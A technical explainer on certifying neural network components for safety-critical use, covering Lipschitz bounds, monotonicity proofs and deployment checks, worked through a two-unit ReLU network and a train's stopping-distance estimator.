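In the two-unit network, the sums entering the units at the input (1, −4) are −2 and 5. Within a radius of 0.5 of that input, the sums change by at most 1.12 and 0.71, so neither changes sign. Throughout that ball, f equals −x₁ + x₂, so its Lipschitz constant there is 1.41 instead of 2.24.

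Xu and Sivaranjani compared 13 algorithms on randomly generated networks with five inputs and two outputs. The smaller networks had 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units, and the larger ones had 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 units. The running time of their algorithms rose roughly in proportion to depth, and the closed-form variants finished almost instantly. On the larger networks, their most accurate variant, Acc, took about as long on one processor core as the split version of LipSDP-Neuron took on three.

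Acc gave bounds more than 10⁷ times tighter than split LipSDP for one network with 40 layers and more than 10⁹ times tighter for one with 60. These ratios need careful interpretation because Acc bounded the slope within a ball of radius 1, where the networks were nearly flat, while LipSDP bounded it over the whole input space. The networks also had random weights, which may behave differently from trained ones. The improvement was more modest for a trained classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 units. The local bounds gave an average certified radius, within which the predicted class cannot change, 6.14 times as large as the one given by the layer product of 236.

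Each local bound also covers only a small region. In the 30-layer example with a product of 3.07 × 10¹⁰, Acc's bound came close to the slope at the centre only when the radius was about 1/25. A simple grid of balls of this radius needs 28 balls along each side, or about 17 million in total, to cover an operating domain of five inputs scaled from 0 to 1. With two inputs, as in the train example, a few hundred balls would be enough.

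### Bounding the slopes in each region

Another family of methods bounds the network's Jacobian, the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for the maximum norm. The method first computes a range for the sum entering each unit over the input region. It then works backwards from the output through the chain rule, replacing the uncertain slope with linear upper and lower limits wherever a unit could be either active or inactive.

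Let d₁ and d₂ be the slopes of the two units in the worked example, each anywhere between 0 and 1. The slopes of f are then 2d₁ − d₂ with respect to x₁ and d₁ + d₂ with respect to x₂. Interval arithmetic gives the ranges −1 to 2 and 0 to 2. In the maximum norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest possible sum of the absolute slopes, so these ranges give a bound of 2 + 2 = 4. The true value is lower, at 3, because no choice of d₁ and d₂ makes both slopes equal to 2.

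Branching removes this error. If the second unit is active, the ranges are −1 to 1 and 1 to 2, and the bound is 3. If it is inactive, the ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, and the bound is again 3, so one split is enough to find the exact constant. Shi and colleagues apply the same idea, called branch and bound, to larger networks. Their method splits the units that cause the most uncertainty, bounds each case separately and keeps the largest result. The search gives a valid bound whenever it stops, and running it longer can tighten that bound.

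On very small models, Shi and colleagues obtained bounds comparable to those of exact methods. They handled convolutional networks that earlier methods for local constants could not. The ranges also give engineers a separate bound for each input and keep the sign of each slope. In the example, the slope with respect to x₂ is never negative, which proves that f is monotone in x₂.

### Exact computation

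In principle, a computer can repeat the worked example's procedure for any ReLU network by going through every pattern of active and inactive units. The number of patterns doubles with each added unit, from four for two units to about 1.1 trillion for 40. The program must also check that some input produces each pattern, because including impossible patterns may make the result larger than the true constant.

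*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists mixed-integer programming and branch and bound among the exact methods, all of which take exponential time. The problem is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so a fast exact algorithm is unlikely. According to Shi and colleagues, an exact method based on mixed-integer programming handled networks of up to tens of neurons. Exact values are still useful for testing other tools, because if a tool's upper bound falls below the exact constant of a small network, the method or its code has an error.

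### CLEVER and sampled gradients

Engineers can also compute the network's slope at many random inputs and take the largest. This is quick and works for networks of any size, but it gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The slope may be steeper between the samples, so the result can't serve as the upper bound that a safety argument needs.

CLEVER, a robustness score published in 2018, is designed to correct for inputs that sampling misses. It draws many batches of inputs near a given point, records the steepest slope in each batch and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. This estimate can exceed the steepest sampled slope, but it is not guaranteed to reach the true maximum.

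Estimating the Lipschitz constant from sampled slopes can fail even for a ReLU network with two units. The function 1,000 · [ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5001)] is flat everywhere except on an interval of width 0.0001, where its slope is 1,000. If an engineer samples 1,000 inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that all of them miss the interval is about 90%. Every recorded slope is then zero, and a distribution fitted to those zeros cannot reveal the slope of 1,000.

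Some methods that appear to give upper bounds also lack a guarantee. Virmaux and Scaman derived a valid bound, but computing it requires a maximisation over all activation patterns in each layer, which takes too much computation for layers of normal width. Their practical algorithm approximates the maximum, and Shi and colleagues point out that the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) computes a certified LipSDP bound for its controller but estimates the corresponding constants of the building from the largest ratios in recorded data. Any conclusion that depends on both the bound and these estimates is only as certain as the estimates.

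Sampling is still useful alongside proof. If a sampled slope exceeds a supposedly proven bound, the proof or the software contains an error. If the two numbers are close, the bound cannot be tightened much. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, check their proofs with a numerical search for the steepest slope. The results they check this way include their correction of the constant for the sigmoid function from 1, a value in earlier literature, to 1/4.

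### Training with a fixed bound

All of these methods analyse a trained network, which may have a large Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, argue that a better estimate cannot compensate if the network was not trained for large certified distances. The alternative is to fix the bound first and keep the network within it during training.

The usual design makes every layer *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz too, and multiplying its output by a fixed factor gives any other bound. For the train's distance estimator, that factor must be at least √(8,000² + 2,000²) ≈ 8,250 m per scaled unit, which is the steepest Euclidean slope of the true stopping distance.

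**Spectral normalisation** divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Training software usually estimates that norm by power iteration, which can give a value slightly too low, so the finished weights need a separate check. For the two-unit network, normalisation divides f by 3.26. This scales the proven bound and the actual constant by the same factor, to 1 and 0.69, so almost a third of the slope the bound allows is still unused.

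Orthogonal layers close much of this gap. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input and preserves every distance, so it has no worst-case direction that could line up with the next layer's. One way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training is to train an unrestricted matrix, subtract its transpose and take the matrix exponential of the result. In two dimensions this always yields a rotation, and training changes only the angle. Other methods use the Cayley transform or an iterative correction. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) constructs orthogonal layers without iterative approximation, which saves memory and time. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that orthogonal layers make the product of the layer constants a meaningful certificate and add limited overhead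 to training.

The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero, which discards the differences between them. **GroupSort** instead divides the values into small groups and sorts each group, which only reorders the values and keeps their norm unchanged. For example, the absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each of its two layers has a norm of √2, so the product is 2. With GroupSort, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger value first, and the second layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. The result is again |x|, but both layers have a norm of 1, so their product equals the true Lipschitz constant.

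**Parametrised layers** combine the weights and the activation in a formula that is 1-Lipschitz for all values of its trainable parameters. One example is x − 2Aᵀσ(Ax)/‖A‖², where A is any non-zero matrix and σ is the ReLU. With a single input and A = 1, this equals −|x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The sandwich layer, which is derived from the LipSDP inequality, had the best average accuracy rank in the comparison in *LDLT ℒ-Lipschitz Network* (2025), at 2.02. Orthogonal layers averaged 3.42 and SLL, another parametrised design, averaged 3.43. The difference between orthogonal layers and SLL is far too small to be significant, so the choice between them can depend on the compute needed for training.

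### What the constraint costs in accuracy

For a classifier whose vector of scores has a Euclidean Lipschitz bound L, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 · L. The factor is √2 rather than 2 because L bounds the change in the whole score vector, so one score cannot fall by the full amount while another rises by the same amount. If the gap is 3 and L is 5, changing the input by less than 0.42 cannot change the class. Computing the radius takes only one evaluation of the network, so it can be done during operation.

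Researchers measure such classifiers by *certified robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Lipschitz networks have long performed poorly on this measure. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that earlier models underfitted even CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and did markedly worse on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Most of these models had no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon brought little improvement.

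LipNeXt has one to two billion parameters and increases certified robust accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over previous Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues also report the best results so far, with and without certification, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and found that performance kept improving as the network grew. This required giving up ordinary convolutions. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign, so their network mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of its internal data. They also avoid attention, the central operation of transformer networks, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

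A certified radius of 1 is small for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 1 corresponds to changing every value by 0.0026, which is less than one of the 255 steps in a standard image file. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value would move the image by about 3.9, well outside the certified radius.

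*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names one other approach that performs as well against Euclidean perturbations, randomised smoothing. This method adds noise to many copies of an image and outputs the class that the classifier predicts most often. It works with any classifier, including one that uses attention, but it needs many evaluations per image, and its certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

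On easy tasks, making a network smoother may barely reduce its accuracy. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two networks on handwritten digits, one with a penalty on steep slopes. Both classified at least 98% of the test images correctly, and the penalised network had lower Lipschitz bounds and resisted attacks better at every radius tested. But a penalty does not set the bound in advance, so such a network still needs a certificate after training.

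For a safety argument, the developer should report the accuracy of both the constrained network and an unconstrained one on the same operational data. If the constraint raises the error rate from 1% to 4%, the network fails on three more demands in every hundred, and a certificate of stability does not compensate for those failures.

### Choosing a method

| Network and purpose | Method | Result |
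|---|---|---|
| Tens of units, or a test case for other tools | Exact search | The Lipschitz constant itself |
| Up to several hundred units, one bound for all inputs | LipSDP-Neuron | Euclidean bound, usually close to the constant |
| Tens of layers with about 100 units each | ECLipsE, or ECLipsE-Gen-Local for small regions | Euclidean bound, looser over large regions |
| Few physical inputs, each needing its own bound | Jacobian bounds with branch and bound | Range of slopes for each input and region |
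| Large image classifier | 1-Lipschitz layers, fixed before training | Certified radius from one evaluation |

The table omits the layer product because it is rarely useful for a network trained without constraints. It takes seconds to compute, though, so it is worth trying first. If it meets the requirement, the analyst needs no other method and has a proof that any assessor can follow. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend a similar order for their own family of algorithms, starting with the closed-form variant and moving to the slower ones if the bound is too loose. For safety certification, they recommend Acc.

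The choice between two otherwise suitable methods can depend on the norm and on the network's architecture. LipSDP and ECLipsE use Euclidean distance. Converting their bounds to the maximum norm may be acceptable for two inputs, where it raises the bound by a factor of at most 1.4, but not for an image. *ECLipsE* treats a convolutional layer as one very large ordinary layer and leaves residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, to future work.

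Jacobian bounds over a grid of speed and deceleration bands are the natural choice for the train's distance estimator, because the network can be small and its two inputs need separate bounds. In the band from 70 to 80 m/s, the true slope with respect to speed never exceeds 100 m per m/s. If the method proves a bound of 180 and the steepest sampled slope is 104, more branching will probably tighten the bound. If the steepest sampled slope is 175, the network itself is too steep, and the developers should retrain it.

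## Proving a network monotone

### The sign of the slope in each region

A Lipschitz bound limits the size of a network's slopes, while monotonicity depends only on their sign. Over a box of inputs, a ReLU network's output never falls as xᵢ rises with the other inputs fixed if and only if the partial derivative with respect to xᵢ (the slope in that direction) is zero or positive in every activation region that overlaps the interior of the box. This condition is sufficient because raising xᵢ moves the input along a straight line through finitely many regions, and the output cannot fall in any of them. If the line runs along a boundary between regions, the same conclusion follows from neighbouring lines because the network is continuous. Conversely, any region with a negative slope contains two inputs that violate monotonicity.

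The two-unit network from the previous section, f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has these slopes:

| First unit | Second unit | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | 2 | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The previous section showed that f is monotone in x₂. It is not monotone in x₁ over the whole plane, because one slope is −1. For example, moving the input from (0, −1) to (0.4, −1) lowers the output from −1 to −1.4. On the unit square, however, 2x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first unit never switches off. Only the slopes 1 and 2 remain, so f is monotone in x₁ there.

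The signs of the weights are sometimes enough to prove a network monotone. The analyst multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, and if no product is negative, the output cannot fall when that input rises. In the example, both paths from x₂ have a product of 1, so f is monotone in x₂ everywhere. The paths from x₁ have products of 2 and −1, so the check is inconclusive for x₁. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) states the criterion correctly for individual paths but illustrates it with the entries of the matrix W₂W₁, which are sums over paths. For f that matrix is (1, 2), which has no negative entry, although f is not monotone in x₁ over the plane. An assessor should therefore reject a proof that checks only the matrix product.

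Checking the signs of the weights also fails to identify many monotone networks. In one network that Liu and colleagues trained to be monotone, the product of the weights was negative along 42,972 of 100,000 paths.

Plots of the output against one input at a time are weaker evidence still. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. Increasing any of four inputs should never lower the network's risk score. For one person in the data, the score rose with each of the four inputs in separate plots. Yet a hypothetical person with lower values of those inputs, and otherwise the same record, received a higher score. Each plot changed only one input from the original record, so the plots could not show how the score behaves when several inputs change.

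### Bounding the slopes by intervals

The general proof that takes the least computation starts by bounding the sum entering each unit. On the unit square, the sum entering the first unit of f lies between 0 and 3, so that unit is always on. The sum entering the second unit lies between −1 and 1, so it may be on or off. The second unit's slope, d₂, is therefore between 0 and 1. The slope of f in x₁ is 2 − d₂, which is at least 1, so f is increasing in x₁.

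On a larger box, with x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0.1 to 1, both units can switch. The slope is then 2d₁ − d₂, and the interval calculation in the previous section gave a range from −1 to 2, which doesn't prove monotonicity because it includes negative slopes. But f is monotone in x₁ on this box too, because a slope of −1 would require the first unit to be off, which needs x₁ below −0.05, and the second to be on, which needs x₁ above 0.1. The interval range includes −1 only because the calculation treats the two units separately.

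Splitting the box at x₁ = 0 solves the problem. In the left half, the second unit is always off and the slope is 2d₁, which is never negative. In the right half, the first unit is always on and the slope is at least 1. Since f is monotone on both halves and continuous where they meet, it is monotone on the whole box. For deeper networks, the bound propagation of Shi and colleagues, described in the previous section, gives tighter slope ranges, and the analyst can split the domain in the same way.

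The proof is hardest where the true slope is close to zero. For example, the slope of the train's stopping distance with respect to speed is zero at standstill. A network that fits this curve well may still dip slightly at low speeds, and no amount of splitting can then prove exact monotonicity. The tolerance τ allows small dips. If the slope is provably at least −0.05 m per m/s below 10 m/s and provably nonnegative above that speed, the estimate can fall by at most 0.5 m as the train goes faster, which is within a τ of 1 m.

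### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Liu and colleagues use one to find the lowest slope anywhere in the box. For each unit, they compute the lowest and highest possible values, l and u, of the incoming sum s. They then introduce a variable z that must be 0 or 1 and add two constraints:

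s ≤ u · z and s ≥ l · (1 − z).

A positive sum forces z to be 1 and a negative sum forces it to be 0, so z shows whether the unit is on. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope is a sum of these variables, each multiplied by a constant. For f, the solver minimises 2z₁ − z₂ over all inputs in the box and all permitted values of z₁ and z₂. On the larger box above, the minimum is 0, which proves monotonicity without any splitting by hand.

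When the sum is exactly zero, the constraints allow z to be either 0 or 1, although Liu and colleagues argue that they force it to be 1. On the unit square, both sums are zero at the corner (0, 0). The solver can therefore choose z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 there and report a slope of −1, although f is monotone on the square. A minimum of zero or more still proves monotonicity, because the extra combinations can only lower the minimum. A negative minimum needs further checking, because it may come from this error. In this example, the analyst can set z₁ to 1 in advance, since the interval calculation has already shown that the first unit never switches off.

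The solver can stop before it finds the exact minimum, because it maintains a proven lower limit on the minimum and monotonicity is proven as soon as that limit reaches zero. In tests, verifying COMPAS networks with 100 units in the first layer took less than four seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical once a problem has around 1,000 integer variables.

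Deeper networks reach that size quickly. Their slopes contain products of the z variables along each path through the hidden layers, and making the problem linear again takes a new variable for every path. Three hidden layers of 20 units require 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 new variables. Liu and colleagues instead divide the network into blocks of two layers and verify each block separately. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network. The converse is false, because two blocks that each reverse the direction together make a monotone network. The developers therefore have to train the network so that each block passes on its own.

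To encourage monotonicity, they add a penalty on negative slopes, measured at 1,024 random inputs in each training step. If verification fails, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. Inputs that need not be monotone get their own units in the intermediate layers, with no connection from the monotone inputs, so the network's output can rise or fall as they increase.

The method also works for smooth activation functions. The analyst divides the range of the incoming sum into intervals and replaces the activation's slope in each interval with its lowest or highest value, whichever gives the lower total. The resulting proof is sound, but the check may fail even if the network is monotone.

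### Searching for a violating pair

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, check the definition of monotonicity directly with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. They encode two copies of the network, with inputs x and x′ from the same box. The conditions are that x and x′ agree in every coordinate except xᵢ, where x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, and that f(x′) < f(x). Any solution is a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the network is monotone in xᵢ on that box.

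For f over the whole plane, (0, −1) and (0.4, −1) form such a pair. No such pair exists on the unit square, and the corner at (0, 0) causes no false alarm because the search compares outputs instead of slopes. The search needs no changes for networks with several hidden layers. The analyst can include the tolerance by changing the last condition to f(x′) < f(x) − τ.

The drawback is that searching over two inputs at once is slow. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 12 units to predict the fuel economy of cars. Finding the worst violating pair for a single input took 48 minutes. A search for just one violating pair can stop sooner if one exists, but a proof of monotonicity has to rule out every pair.

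Ordinary training does little to prevent such violations. In the fuel economy data, 53% of the test inputs belonged to at least one pair that violated monotonicity in engine displacement. For a network that predicts heart disease from data including blood pressure and cholesterol, the figure was 99% when the prediction had to be monotone in both.

### Repairing the output

A network that fails the check can still form part of a monotone component. Sivaraman and colleagues replace its output at x with the largest output at any point that is no higher than x in the monotone inputs and equal to x in the others. They call this the *upper envelope*. It is monotone because raising a monotone input only enlarges the set of points over which the solver takes the maximum. The *lower envelope* uses the smallest output at any point that is no lower than x in the monotone inputs, again with the other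 inputs fixed.

With several monotone inputs, the solver has to vary them together. If it searched along each input separately and took the largest result, the repaired output could still decrease as an input increases. For example, the search from (3, 5) would reach (3, 3), but the search from (7, 5) would not, because (3, 3) differs from (7, 5) in both inputs. The repaired output could then be lower at (7, 5) than at (3, 5).

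Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better. In a safety argument, the choice should depend on the hazard. Suppose the train's estimator gives 2,000 m at 60 m/s and 1,950 m at 62 m/s, with equal brakes. The upper envelope raises the second estimate to at least 2,000 m, while the lower envelope reduces the first to at most 1,950 m. Because a short estimate is dangerous, the developers should use the upper envelope, which never shortens an estimate.

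The repair also preserves a Lipschitz bound L on a box. Suppose the upper envelope at x takes its value from a lower input x′, and let y be any other input. Let y′ be x′ with each monotone coordinate lowered to its value in y wherever it is higher, and every other coordinate set to its value in y. Then y′ is one of the inputs over which the envelope at y is taken, and it is no further from x′ than y is from x. The envelope at y is therefore at most L · ‖x − y‖ below the envelope at x. Swapping x and y gives the other half of the bound.

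The repair had little effect on accuracy. For the fuel economy network, the mean squared error was 9.33 before the repair and between 9.19 and 9.63 after it, depending on which inputs had to be monotone. Sivaraman and colleagues also retrained networks on the counterexamples, which removed an average of 62% of the violations on test data. Retraining alone therefore does not guarantee monotonicity, and they combine it with the envelope.

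The main difficulty is that the solver has to run for every prediction, which took a few seconds for small networks and longer for larger ones. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), which summarises the reviewers' opinions, warns that this may require too much computation for many applications. A train's on-board computer would also need a guaranteed response time, and the solver would become safety-relevant software. Developers would have to specify a safe response, such as applying the brakes, for when the solver runs out of time.

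### How hard the check is

Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A short counterexample, such as a violating pair of inputs, is enough to refute monotonicity, but no known method decides every case in a reasonable time.

Wurm's 2026 paper gives a more explicit construction. It turns a logical formula into a network g with outputs between 0 and 1 that is zero everywhere exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. It then adds an input t, from 0 to 1, and outputs ReLU(g(z) − t). If g is zero everywhere, this output is always zero and therefore monotone in t. If g equals some c > 0 at an input z, the output falls from c to 0 as t rises from 0 to c. A fast method for checking monotonicity would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, which has no known fast general method.

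The 2026 paper concludes that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, so the same solvers apply. Liu and colleagues had called monotonicity the greater challenge because it concerns the whole domain instead of a small neighbourhood. The two statements are compatible because the problems are equally hard in the worst case, but a typical monotonicity check has more cases to examine, since more units can switch on or off over a large domain.

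Wurm shows that the check is ∀ℝ-hard for networks with sigmoid activations, which are smooth S-shaped curves. This means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. According to Wurm, this is why existing checkers either accept only piecewise linear networks or cannot settle every case.

### Non-negative weights, min-max networks and lattices

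Developers don't need to check a network for monotonicity if they choose an architecture that is monotone for all values of its parameters. The simplest such architecture uses only non-negative weights, so the product of the weights along every path from input to output is non-negative. If increasing an input should lower the output, as with the train's available deceleration, developers reverse the input's sign before feeding it to the network.

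A ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as the input moves along a straight line. Each unit computes the larger of zero and a weighted sum. Non-negative weighted sums of convex functions are convex, and so is the larger of two convex functions, so every layer's outputs are convex functions of the network's input. The stopping-distance formula v²/(2b) is convex, so the restriction does not harm an estimator that follows it.

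Many monotone quantities level off instead, as min(x, 1) does at x = 1. A convex function's value at 1 cannot exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2. For min(x, 1), the value at 1 is 1 and the average is 0.5, so every convex approximation has an error of at least 0.25 at one of these three points. More units or training data cannot reduce the largest error below 0.25.

A min-max network removes the restriction. It computes groups of linear functions with non-negative weights on the monotone inputs, takes the largest value in each group, and outputs the smallest of these. For example, if one group contains only x and another contains only the constant 1, the network computes min(x, 1) exactly. Liu and colleagues say that such networks can approximate any monotone function in theory but do not work well in practice. One likely reason is that a single linear function determines the output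 at each input, so each training example adjusts only a small part of the network.

A lattice stores output values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. It is monotone if the stored values never decrease as any one input increases. Even with two grid points per input, the table has 2ᵐ entries for m inputs, or 8,192 for the 13 inputs of COMPAS. Deep lattice networks therefore combine many small lattices with layers that rescale and mix the inputs. Sivaraman and colleagues consider lattices structurally rigid, and the versions Liu and colleagues tested needed more parameters than their own networks.

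### A Lipschitz network plus a linear term

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, obtain monotonicity from a Lipschitz bound. They start with a network g that satisfies

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ · (|x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₘ − yₘ|)

and add λ times the sum of the inputs that must be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · Σ xᵢ.

If one of those inputs rises by t, g falls by at most λt and the added term rises by λt, so f cannot fall.

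The slope of f in each monotone input lies between 0 and 2λ, so the construction also provides a Lipschitz bound for each of these inputs. The developers can choose a different λ for each input by rescaling the inputs. For the train, the true slope reaches 8,000 m per scaled unit of speed, so λ must be at least 4,000 m for speed. The minimum for the reversed deceleration is 1,000 m. With smaller values, the estimator would still be monotone but could not match the true stopping distance.

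Kitouni and colleagues keep g within its bound by limiting the sum of absolute weights in each column of every weight matrix and using the GroupSort activation, as in the Lipschitz layers of the previous section. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams add in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) that suitably normalised networks of this kind can approximate every monotone function with a bounded slope.

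Although both papers say that the construction does not work with other norms, such as the Euclidean norm, the proof of monotonicity still holds for a Euclidean bound, because changing one input by t moves the input point by a distance of t in either norm. However, a Euclidean bound narrows the range of functions that the network can represent. For f to be flat in two monotone inputs at once, g needs a slope of −λ in both. Its Euclidean slope would then be √2 · λ, which exceeds the bound. An assessor can therefore accept the monotonicity proof for such a network but should expect a poorer fit.

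Kitouni and colleagues developed the method for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The collider's experiments produce more than 100 terabytes of data per second, far more than they can store, so software called a trigger filters the collisions in real time. The network detects decays of particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. These particles typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, and their decay products have high momentum.

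In the simulated training data, however, the most extreme distances and momenta were more common among background events. An unconstrained network therefore learned to reject particles that had travelled unusually far, which are especially interesting to physicists. To correct for this pattern in the data, which the physicists knew to be misleading, Kitouni and colleagues required the score to rise with both distance and momentum. The constrained network then kept a nearly constant share of decays at all lifetimes above a few picoseconds, although it kept a few per cent fewer decays overall than the unconstrained network.

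The network has four inputs and three layers of 20 units, with λ = 2, and runs four times faster than the combination of decision trees it was meant to replace. In 2021 LHCb was still considering it as the main selection algorithm. According to Nolte and colleagues, the experiment was using it to collect data in 2022. A wrong decision by the network loses data but injures nobody, so this use shows that the method is practical but provides no precedent for a safety approval.

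### The difference of two monotone networks

A component that should not be monotone can still be built from monotone parts. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference p − q of two networks that are monotone in every input. On a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, the network's output lies between p(a) − q(b) and p(b) − q(a), so evaluating p and q at those two corners is enough to bound it on the entire box.

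The bounds depend on how the network divides the function between p and q. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example 1 − |x − 1| on the interval from 0 to 2, where the true output lies between 0 and 1. With p = x and q = 2 · max(x − 1, 0), the bounds are −2 and 2. With p = min(x, 1) and q = max(x − 1, 0), they narrow to −1 and 1. No division gives narrower bounds, because the width between them is at least the total of the function's rises and falls, which is 2 here.

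Training can penalise the width of the bounds directly. In the experiments, this brought the width to within 0.5% of the theoretical minimum. Calculating the bounds was orders of magnitude faster than with CROWN and α-CROWN, two widely used verification methods, and on deep networks the bounds were only 5.1% wider than those of α-CROWN.

Fingerhut and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, but their results show small losses in most cases. The share of unexplained variance rose from 0.6% to 1.2% for a three-layer model of a pendulum, and from 0.02% to 1.05% for a four-layer model of a simple function of one variable. Despite the name, a mixed-monotone network as a whole is certain to be monotone in a given input only if q does not depend on that input. Developers can ensure this by removing the input's connections to q.

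### Accuracy, effort and inspection

Enforcing a correct direction seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. On COMPAS, Liu and colleagues obtained 68.8% with their certified network, compared with 67.9% for a deep lattice network, 67.8% for a min-max network and 67.3% for non-negative weights. The test set had only 1,235 people, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the ranking is weak evidence that one method is more accurate than another. Their comparison also doesn't include an unconstrained network.

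Sivaraman and colleagues compared methods on house prices in Boston, where prices should rise with the number of rooms. The unconstrained network had a mean squared error of 14.4. Retraining on counterexamples and adding the envelope reduced it to 11.5. The deep lattice network had an error of 15.9 and the min-max network had an error of 30.9. These are small data sets, and the results do not show how the methods would perform on a component with many more inputs.

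The methods differ more in the work they require:

| Method | Effort | What an assessor must inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights or min-max network | Training only | Sign of every weight on a path from a monotone input |
| Lattice network | Training only | Order of neighbouring table values, and signs in the other layers |
| Lipschitz network plus linear term | Training only | Column sums of the weights, slope of the activation, size of the added term |
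| Interval bounds | One calculation per sub-box | Whether the sub-boxes cover the domain, and the slope range in each |
| Mixed-integer program | Seconds for 100 units, then rising steeply | Limits l and u for every unit, and the solver's proven lower limit |
| Search for a violating pair | Possibly hours, even for small networks | Description of both copies, and the solver's proof that no pair exists |
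| Envelope | A solver run for every prediction | The solver, its response time and the fallback |

Two errors in a mixed-integer proof are particularly dangerous. The first is setting a limit l or u too narrow, which makes the program exclude some inputs in the domain, and the slope may be negative at some of those. The second is reporting the lowest slope the solver has found so far instead of the proven lower limit on the slope. Only the proven limit supports the claim, because the lowest slope found so far can be higher than the true minimum.

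For a new component, an architecture that guarantees monotonicity is usually the better choice. The developers can retrain it without searching for another proof, and the assessor needs only simple arithmetic on the weights. The Lipschitz network with a linear term especially suits the train's estimator because it also provides the slope bound for each input. If a supplier delivers a finished network, the analyst should first try interval bounds with splitting, then use a solver for the sub-boxes still undecided.

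## Checking that the proof holds for the deployed software

The proofs in the two previous sections assume exact weights and exact arithmetic. A train's on-board computer runs a compiled program that rounds almost every result and may use compressed weights. An assessor therefore needs evidence that the proven property also holds for that program.

| Difference | How it can break the certificate | How to notice |
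|---|---|---|
| Floating-point rounding | Outputs depart slightly from their exact values | Compare with a run in higher precision, and bound the error |
| Quantisation | Rounded weights define another function | Repeat the proof on the stored integers |
| Input scaling | Slopes in physical units change | Run recorded physical inputs through the whole component |
| Compiler, library or hardware | Sums run in another order or precision | Compare outputs bit for bit on fixed inputs after each change |
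| Error in the verifier | The "proven" bound is false | Search for violations, and check the proof independently |
| Retraining | The proof concerns the old weights | Compare checksums of the proved and installed weights |

### A norm estimated from below

Power iteration is the usual way to estimate a layer's spectral norm during training. It starts with a vector v and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate at each step is ‖Wv‖/‖v‖.

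The first layer of the two-unit network has the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1), so WᵀW has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2). For the starting vector v = (1, 0), Wv is (2, 1) and the estimate of the norm is √5 ≈ 2.236. The next vector is WᵀWv = (5, 1), which W maps to (11, 4), and the estimate rises to √(137/26) ≈ 2.295. One more step gives 2.302, and the true norm is 2.303. Each estimate measures the stretch in a single direction, so it can never exceed the norm, which is the largest stretch, and is usually below it.

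A layer "bound" of 2.295 is therefore false. The error is only 0.3%, but if 30 layers each had the same relative error, the product of their bounds could be 10% too low. An unlucky starting vector can cause a much larger error. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, power iteration from (0, 1) returns 1 instead of 3, however many iterations it runs.

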